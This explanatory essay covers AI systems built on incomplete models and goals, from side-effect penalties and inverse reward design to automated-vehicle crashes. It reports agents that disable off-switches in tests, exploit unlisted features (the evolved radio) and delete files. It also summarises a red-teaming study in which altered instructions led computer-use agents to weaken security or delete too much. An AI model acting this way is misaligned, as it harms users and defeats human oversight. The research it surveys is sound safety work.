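Suppose a learner's chances of finding a missing action on successive attempts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which falls towards one half, so a learner that explores forever still has only a 50% chance of finding the action. If the chance were instead 1% on every attempt, the probability of 500 failures in a row would be under 1%. The negative result holds even if the learner knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth. Halpern and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of a proof that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, without knowing the proof.

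Learning to fly a helicopter is a favourable case for discovering actions, because a program can divide the possible control movements into a finite set and test them at random. Every action that the program could discover is already in that set, so the designer still has to supply a list, though listing candidate actions is much easier than listing useful ones. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), a human expert tells the learner about factors it has not considered. The learner reached optimal policies in problems with about a million states, but it relied on an expert who already knew what was missing.

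### Agents that are part of their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that some omissions are unavoidable. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy has no well-defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than the world, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. An exact model of her world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is.

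So Emmy's list of possible worlds cannot contain a full description of the true one. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, she lacks *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment starts with a probability above zero. Bayes' rule still limits her prediction error relative to each hypothesis on her list. If error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, her total error exceeds that of a hypothesis h with starting probability π(h) by at most ln(1 / π(h)). In the door example this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many times the robot tries. But the 0.6 hypothesis is itself wrong, and its error exceeds that of the true description by 0.046 per try on average.

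Demski and Garrabrant list problems beyond prediction: beliefs that never settle, probabilities that don't match frequencies, and mistakes about causes. The first would occur if the robot's door opened about 38.7% of the time, because the two hypotheses would then be equally close to the truth. The robot would become nearly certain of one, then of the other, and keep switching forever.

Making the list as long as possible isn't enough either. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. But no computer program can simulate AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has its actual environment on its list. A technique called reflective oracles avoids this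 problem by having agents answer at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox, but it requires agents with unlimited computing power.

Critics could object that no robot needs an exact model of everything. Demski and Garrabrant partly agree. They allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics but be unable to work out most of the consequences. They argue that probability theory has no standard account of this situation, because it assumes that anyone who holds a belief also knows everything that follows from it. The objection is stronger for the parcel robot than they allow. Its model lacks a trolley because nobody thought to include one, although even a robot far smaller than its building could easily have represented it.

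### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton published the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, summarised an earlier talk by Javed as saying that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the optimal policy. If they are right, an agent does better to keep adjusting a rough solution than to search for a final one.

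For example, suppose the robot's door now opens 90% of the time by day and 10% at night, and the robot has no clock and can store only one number. The best fixed estimate is 50%, which is badly wrong both day and night. If the robot keeps updating the number from its last few tries, the estimate will be close to 90% for most of the day and close to 10% for most of the night. The door's daily pattern never changes, but the door seems to change because the robot cannot store that pattern. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this effect when it says that a world much larger than the agent looks ever-changing to it.

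Javed and Sutton doubt that faster computers would shrink the gap, even though a robot with a clock and more memory could learn both figures. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one of their reasons, which is that more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, so they have more to represent. The paper contrasts their view with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024). On that view, training in a rich enough set of simulations would lead an agent to the process that generates reality, so it would work in the real world without further learning.

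Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, turned the hypothesis into mathematics by placing the agent inside its environment. Their environment is one that can run any computation through simple local rules, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells. An agent is a finite patch of it. They prove that such an agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, so it is always smaller than its world. They then give it a goal called *interactivity*:

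interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, here the agent's own inputs and outputs. The score is high when future behaviour is complex but the past makes it predictable. Since nobody can compute K in general, Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning.

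In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with ReLU units, a standard non-linear design, soon failed to produce any predictable pattern. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, continued to produce them, and did much better with more layers. The result is a useful warning that ordinary networks may cope poorly with endless learning. It is weaker support for the hypothesis, because the goal rewards change, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition. The experiment also had no outside world, so it could not show that delivering parcels, or any other useful task, is a big-world problem.

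A small agent may also do well with a fixed, well-chosen simplification of its environment. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the big world hypothesis and studies small, finite sets of abstract states that support near-optimal decisions in environments with infinitely many states. For example, a delivery robot can ignore nearly everything in a building. Whether it needs to keep learning depends on whether what it ignores stays irrelevant, which the building's size alone does not determine.

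### Learning with no final answer

Abel and colleagues trace the fixed list to habits in the field. They identify three "dogmas": researchers model environments in detail but hardly model agents, treat learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution, and assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising a reward. The second follows naturally from the MDP, which always has an optimal policy to find.

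The exact conditions for the third are known. A reward of the usual kind can express a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which rules out the preferences of anyone who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared. Another rules out some common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues would keep rewards and MDPs as important special cases. Their position paper leaves open how to measure the progress of an agent that never finishes learning.

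Bowling and Elelimy propose an answer. They replace the MDP with a *history process*, in which the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. There is no list of states and no assumption that anything ever repeats. Since an optimal policy may not exist, they judge an agent by its regret over the situations it actually met. At each moment t, with history hₜ, they compare the reward it could expect from then on with what it could expect if it changed its policies in some systematic way φ, for instance by always taking the detour:

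regret(φ) = average over t of ( E[reward from t on with φ | hₜ] − E[reward from t on without φ | hₜ] )

An agent is *hindsight rational* if this average tends to zero, or below, for every change on some agreed list.

One objection to regret is that nobody can observe what an untried policy would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy reply that an agent that acts with enough randomness can estimate this from what did happen. They concede that regret cannot rank two agents, because each meets different situations. This is a large concession, because a robot that drives down a flight of stairs on its first day and breaks has almost no regret in the long run, since no policy would earn it anything from the bottom of the stairs.

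Their formalism still assumes a finite set of actions, a finite set of observations, and a reward that depends only on those two. Anything may happen in the building, but the robot perceives it only through the sensors its designer chose and responds only with the movements its designer chose.

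## What happens to the things a goal does not mention?

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two hypothetical examples of agents that do harm while achieving their goals. In one, a user tells a softbot, a program that plans commands on real computers, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting the user's LaTeX documents, which have no backup. In the other, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. The title comes from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not injure a human being.

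Even if the softbot has a perfect model of the world and can predict that a plan will delete the documents, its goal gives it no reason to prefer a plan that keeps them. A *side effect* is a change that an action causes but the stated goal does not mention.

### Standing orders for a softbot

Weld and Etzioni gave a classical planner two kinds of standing order. The stricter one, dont-disturb(C), forbids any action that makes C false where it was true at the start. If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after the j-th action, a plan must satisfy this condition for every j and every substitution θ of names for variables:

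if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Setting C to "f is on the backup tape, or f is still a file" protects the documents. Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with every standing order, which takes little computing time. Deleting paper.tex would violate this order, so the planner either copies the file to tape first or looks for another way to free space. If the planner finds no safe plan, the softbot should refuse the user's request.

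The milder order, restore(C), applies only at the end of the plan, and the user's goal takes priority over it. A softbot that has to uncompress a file to print it will compress the file again afterwards.

These orders protect only what somebody has thought to list. Weld and Etzioni kept the usual assumptions of classical planning, and ended by asking how to weaken two of them: that the planner has complete information, and that nobody else changes the world. They also noted that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and asked how many the planner should break. An order to use as few as possible might force the planner to compare every plan that achieves the goal.

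### The frame problem in reverse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raised the problem in reinforcement learning. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can penalize that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption.

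In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues suggest that this is related to the frame problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that in both cases a designer has to specify what should stay unchanged as well as what should change. But the usual defaults are opposite, since STRIPS leaves an omitted fact as it was, while a robot can change a fact its reward omits in any way without penalty.

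Many proposed remedies are meant to give goals their own persistence assumption, so that the robot leaves unmentioned things alone unless it has a good reason to change them. Amodei and colleagues argue that this default is sensible because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so side effects are likely to be harmful on average.

### When an incomplete goal is certain to do harm

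*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when pursuing an incomplete goal must eventually make things worse. In its model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each attribute. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Once these resources are used up, a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot's goal depends on only J of the L attributes, and it pursues that goal as far as it can.

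Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the goal. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that diversity and well-being start high:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | Utility |
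| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, and someone who checked on it partway would see both numbers rising.

The theorem is more general. It covers any continuous goal that omits at least one attribute and always scores more of a mentioned attribute as better. Pursuing such a goal to its limit pushes utility below any chosen level u if two conditions hold:

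- The states that are both feasible and worth at least u form a compact set, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the state stays feasible and worth at least u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u.

The proof starts with the set of states worth at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states scores highest on the robot's goal. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an attribute the goal omits, use the freed resources to raise one it mentions, and score higher. The new state scores higher than every state in the set, so it must lie outside the set. A robot that maximizes its score therefore ends up in a state worth less than u.

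The first condition holds if, for example, each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last relative to the resources it uses. It fails if attributes always trade one for one, because total utility then stays the same however unbalanced they become. The table shows why the second condition also matters. Utility stops falling at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero.

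The theorem is mainly a warning about open-ended goals such as revenue. It does not cover a goal like "deliver this parcel", because the robot can complete it and further effort then achieves nothing more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore lists the theorem with work on limiting how hard a system optimises.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its present value, so any gain on the goal is a real gain. In the second, the person revises the goal at regular intervals, each time choosing the J attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Revision improves the outcome as long as those attributes clearly matter more than the rest, the robot changes the world slowly between revisions, and it never wastes resources. If the robot could waste resources, it might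 destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state.

These remedies suit a person who has too many values to write down at once. To choose the most important attributes, that person must rank all L of them, including those the goal leaves out. Neither remedy helps much with an attribute that nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

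### The evolved radio

Designers can also fail to specify where a result should come from. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer evolved electronic circuits. The computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches, measured each circuit's output, and bred new designs from the best ones. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, without capacitors. The score rewarded a steady frequency near the target. It also rewarded a strong output, even noise, because transistors are extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance.

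Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial.

Nobody had listed the PCs as part of the problem, and the score did not depend on where the signal came from. Other circuits relied on other laboratory equipment. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope that measured them, and others stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench lost power.

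Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit. The search that produced it used no knowledge of radio and kept whatever scored well, so a system does not have to be clever to exploit something its designers left out.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a reward with particular surroundings in mind. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, where it works. Then the robot meets lava, which her reward does not penalise, and drives through it.

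Their method, *inverse reward design*, treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. A route's reward is w·φ, where φ counts the route's features, such as cells of grass, and w gives each feature a weight. Suppose Alice wrote the weights w̃ for the training environment M̃. The probability that w is what she really wants is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp( β w·φ̃ ) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes her reward produces in training, and β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards she might have written would have done.

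No training route crosses lava, so the entry for lava in φ̃ is zero. A weight of −10 on lava therefore fits the evidence as well as a weight of +10. The robot samples likely weights and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. If the sample includes −10, the robot goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar good thing, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask its designer instead.

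Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that the method assumes the reward is right for the training environment. If Alice's training maps had contained vases and her reward had sent the robot through them, the method would have taken this as evidence that she does not mind broken vases.

### Penalising the robot for what it changes

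Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty for disturbing the world, so the designer does not have to list what matters. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 and each step costs 0.1. A four-step route breaks a vase, and a six-step route avoids it:

| Route | Without a penalty | With a penalty of 0.3 for the vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four steps, vase broken | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Six steps, vase intact | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

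Any penalty above 0.2 makes the longer route better. If the vase blocks the only route and that route takes four steps, a penalty above 0.6 makes the robot stay where it is. The designer therefore has to choose a penalty large enough to save the vase when the robot can go around it, but small enough to let the robot break eggs for an omelette.

In general, the robot receives its reward minus β·d(s; s′), where d measures how far the current state s departs from a *baseline* state s′. *Relative reachability* defines this distance as

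d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over every state x in the model. In the simplest version, with predictable actions, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. The distance is then the share of states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

In the vase example, the vase is intact in half the model's states. Breaking it makes all of those states unreachable, so d is 0.5, and any β above 0.4 protects the vase. An older measure gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the robot broke one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this because it rises with each broken vase, but in this simple version it levels off quickly. Breaking one vase gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875, so the hundredth adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight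 to the states people value most. That would help, but someone would again have to supply information about what matters.

The choice of baseline caused stranger behaviour in their simulated tests:

- *The starting state.* In a conveyor-belt restaurant, the robot took a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.
- *The state if the robot had never acted.* A robot earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have done without the robot.
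- *The state if the robot had skipped only its latest action.* The robot did neither of these things.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures disturbance by its effect on other goals the robot might have had. Broken factory equipment, for example, gets in the way of making many different products. If ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty for action a in state s is

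penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the robot maximises

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could still get for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose this sum is 10 and breaking the vase lowers the Qᵢ by a total of 4. With Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 4/10, or about 0.27, which is enough to make the robot take the longer route.

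Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues created each goal by assigning random rewards to the states of small grid worlds, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects. Random goals can work because an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others.

In "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation", Turner et al. ran five tests, which included leaving a crate where the robot could still move it, not bumping into a person, and not disabling an off-switch. Attainable utility preservation passed all five, the original version of relative reachability passed three, and ordinary Q-learning passed two. Turner et al. attribute their method's advantage to two design choices, the step-by-step baseline and a penalty for gains in ability as well as losses. They expect relative reachability to pass all five as well if it adopts both.

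Penalising only losses would not deter a robot from disabling its off-switch, because a robot that disables the switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that has been shut down. The penalty must therefore cover gains too. The method passed this test only when it had a perfect model of the environment, and a version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed.

### A penalty protects only what the model records

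The main objection to these penalties is that they depend on how the designer describes the world. Suppose the robot's model records positions but not vases. "Vase intact" and "vase broken" are then the same state, so R and every Qᵢ have the same value for both. The penalty is zero for any β or λ, and the robot takes the four-step route. Adding auxiliary goals would not help, because they would assign rewards to the same states. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes such gaps as inevitable in practice.

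Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a partial answer. In a harder version of the lava test, the robot had no lava indicator and received 50 numbers for each patch of ground. Alice fitted her reward to readings from dirt, grass and the target. Lava gave different readings, so rewards that penalised lava fitted her choice as well as rewards that did not. The robot avoided the lava.

The method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target and Alice based her reward on the labels. The labels do not depend on the readings in a simple, linear way, so the robot had more trouble finding rewards based on the readings that would produce the behaviour she wanted, and judging how uncertain to be about those rewards. The robot therefore needs readings that distinguish lava from safe ground, though not a name for lava, and it copes best when the designer's reward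 depends on those readings in a simple way. Even unprocessed readings can fail, because if they were plain colour values, probably no reward of the simple form w·φ would match what Alice wants.

Recording as much as possible creates a different problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, even ordinary movement eventually changes small details such as the weather. If the penalty counts all these changes, either the robot does nothing or the penalty has to be so weak that it also permits serious harm. Someone still has to distinguish harmless changes, such as a slightly different breeze, from serious ones, such as a hurricane.

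Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driver program stops acting. They also discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in wind that could knock over a vase. With the step-by-step baseline, the robot is penalized when it opens the door, and closing it doesn't reduce that penalty, so the robot has no incentive to close the door.

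The objection therefore still applies, but more narrowly. With penalties, designers can avoid naming every vase, but the robot still has to detect the vases, and someone has to decide which changes count.

### Harm from harmless instructions

Language models have words for vases, backups and passwords, so missing vocabulary is less of a problem for them. But they still have to work out which unstated limits a user wants. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent was asked to set up a restricted account for remote login. It turned on password login for the whole machine, which weakened its security.

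The study began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a collection of tests on working computers. A language model wrote 361 slightly altered instructions, each paired with a harm it could plausibly lead to. Other models checked that each instruction still resembled an ordinary request and had a safe interpretation. An agent then carried out the instruction. If no harm resulted, a model revised the wording and the agent tried again, for up to ten rounds.

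With OpenAI's GPT-5 revising the instructions, this process led to harm in the following shares of cases:

| Agent | Operating system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, caused harm in 85% to 87% of a smaller sample of 120. The automatic judge rated the harm high or critical in about one in ten of the Haiku cases.

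These figures measure how often a determined search finds a harmful wording, so they are far higher than the rate a user should expect. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks whose original wording caused no harm in repeated runs. In most successful cases, the model had to revise the first altered instruction. The automatic judge also made mistakes. Three researchers checked a sample of the harms it reported and confirmed about 80%.

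Many of the harmful wordings also caused harm with other models, though. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed harmful wordings to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the wordings caused harm at least once.

Jones and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent worked towards the harmful result, and excluded slips such as clicking the wrong button. Many of the failures involved limits the user had not stated. For example, vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much. This happened even though a language model, unlike the 1994 softbot, does not need a standing order telling it that people value their files.

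## Can a system be kept within the conditions it was designed for?

A designer who cannot model everything that matters can instead try to keep the system in conditions where the model is good enough. A parcel robot that works only at night in a locked building will encounter a few cleaners but no crowds. Automated driving is a good test of this approach because companies declare in advance the conditions in which their systems are meant to operate, and outside investigators examine the crashes.

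An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the declared set of conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, under which it is meant to work. The term entered federal policy in 2016, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The report describes the limits that Uber set for its test cars in Tempe, Arizona. The cars were allowed to drive themselves at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. They also had to stay on routes that Uber had already mapped in detail. The software enforced the route limit by preventing anyone from switching on automated driving elsewhere, but the person in the driver's seat was responsible for keeping to the weather limits.

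An operational design domain lists conditions but few of the events that can occur under them. For example, a dry, mapped road with a 45 mph limit may still have a mattress lying on it. The designers therefore also need a model of events inside the domain, which can have the same gaps as any other model.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Older safety standards for car electronics deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs when every part works as designed. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", and it sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

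| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | The car stops for a person on a marked crossing, as the designers intended. | Low sun blinds the camera, and the designers know it. |
| **Unknown** | Nobody thought of a runaway shopping trolley, but the car brakes for it anyway. | Nobody thought of the scenario, and the car does something dangerous. |

Developers are supposed to shrink both unsafe groups. For a known unsafe scenario, they can improve the car or narrow its domain, such as by keeping it off the road at sunset. They have to look for unknown ones by driving many miles, varying simulations at random and studying accidents. Each discovery moves a scenario into the "known" row. Since nobody can list the unknown scenarios that are left, developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

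Mileage can partly support that argument. If an event has probability p per mile, the chance of driving N miles without it is about e^(−pN), which drops below 5% once pN exceeds 3. So N miles without the event are good evidence that it happens fewer than 3 times per N miles on average. The robotaxi company Cruise drove more than five million miles before one of its cars was first involved in injuring a pedestrian. A record like that supports a rate below about one in 1.7 million miles if future driving resembles past driving, but it can't be used to predict how the first injury will happen.

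### Tempe: a pedestrian with no reason to cross

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any marked crossing. The car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, the speed was about 45 mph, and Uber's fleet had driven this route some 50,000 times.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It could give a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, so it could predict that the person would cross only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It also gave no goal to unknown objects, labelled "other", and treated them as stationary.

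Whenever an object's class changed, the software also ignored its earlier positions. NTSB reconstructed what this did to the woman with the bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
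| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time and kept detecting her. But each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road, and whenever a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the road. NTSB's braking tests imply that a driver could still have stopped by braking hard about two seconds before impact. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

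Another design choice then used up most of the time left before the car hit her at 39 mph. To avoid violent braking at false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding, without alerting the operator during that second. If the car could then no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

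Uber was relying on the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

Uber knew that pedestrians might cross between junctions, so this crash does not belong in the "unknown" row. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing this, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. The company relied on the human operator to handle it. Its software had a class for pedestrians but did not include crossing between junctions among the things a pedestrian might do.

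Uber's repairs closely matched the failures. The new software could predict that a pedestrian might cross the road anywhere, kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and braked immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. This was an easy test because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

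After the crash, Uber also changed its radar frequencies and left the Volvo's own emergency braking on during automated driving. This less specific repair may have been more useful. Uber had previously switched the braking off, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A second system helps against omissions that nobody has identified, as long as its designers did not leave out the same things.

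### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that did the harm

When a self-driving car can no longer drive normally, it needs to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car's attempt to reach this condition injured a woman.

A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a self-driving Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

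An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released in a regulatory filing, explains the decision. The car's response to a collision depended partly on the location of the impact, which the software determined from its record of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, off to the side. The software therefore registered a side impact, and the car pulled over. It would have made an emergency stop if the software had registered a frontal impact.

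The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and the car kept driving. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which makes the crash the kind of case ISO 21448 was written for. In planning terms, a condition on an action was neglected, because pulling over reduces risk only if nobody is under the car. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it.

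Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent concluded in its summary that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. Koopman, citing a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The figures narrowly support Koopman. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph and had 21.5 feet in which to stop, which required about half the acceleration of gravity if the brakes responded immediately, or about 0.7 of it after a delay of 0.2 seconds. A car can brake that hard on a good road, but it would have had to recognise the danger almost instantly, and Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

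Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the software could make a car pull over when it should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision.

Koopman proposes a broader remedy: after any detected collision, the car should wait briefly for a person to look. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged the company to get them out of the way quickly.

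### San Francisco, 2025: too many cars asking for help

Waiting for a person can also cause problems, as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, found two years later in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

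Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask staff to confirm its choice, a precaution from the early days of the service. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and their requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

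This can happen abruptly. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 90, the queue grows by 30 a minute and reaches 900 after half an hour, so the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each car is following a sensible rule, and testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem.

What was missing was therefore a link to the world outside the car, namely the other cars and the limited number of people they all depend on. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary on the outage published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car independently.

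Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would revise the confirmation procedure and its emergency plans. These measures address the cause Waymo identified. Waymo reported how many signals the cars crossed but not how many cars got stuck, so it is hard to judge from its account how large the problem was.

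### Roadworks and floods in 2026

By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. Expansion makes this likely even if the software improves, because each new city adds conditions the cars did not face in earlier driving.

Roadworks have been a recurring problem because they can take a road outside the domain, sometimes overnight, and the car has to detect the change. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 4,000 Waymo cars were recalled in June after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

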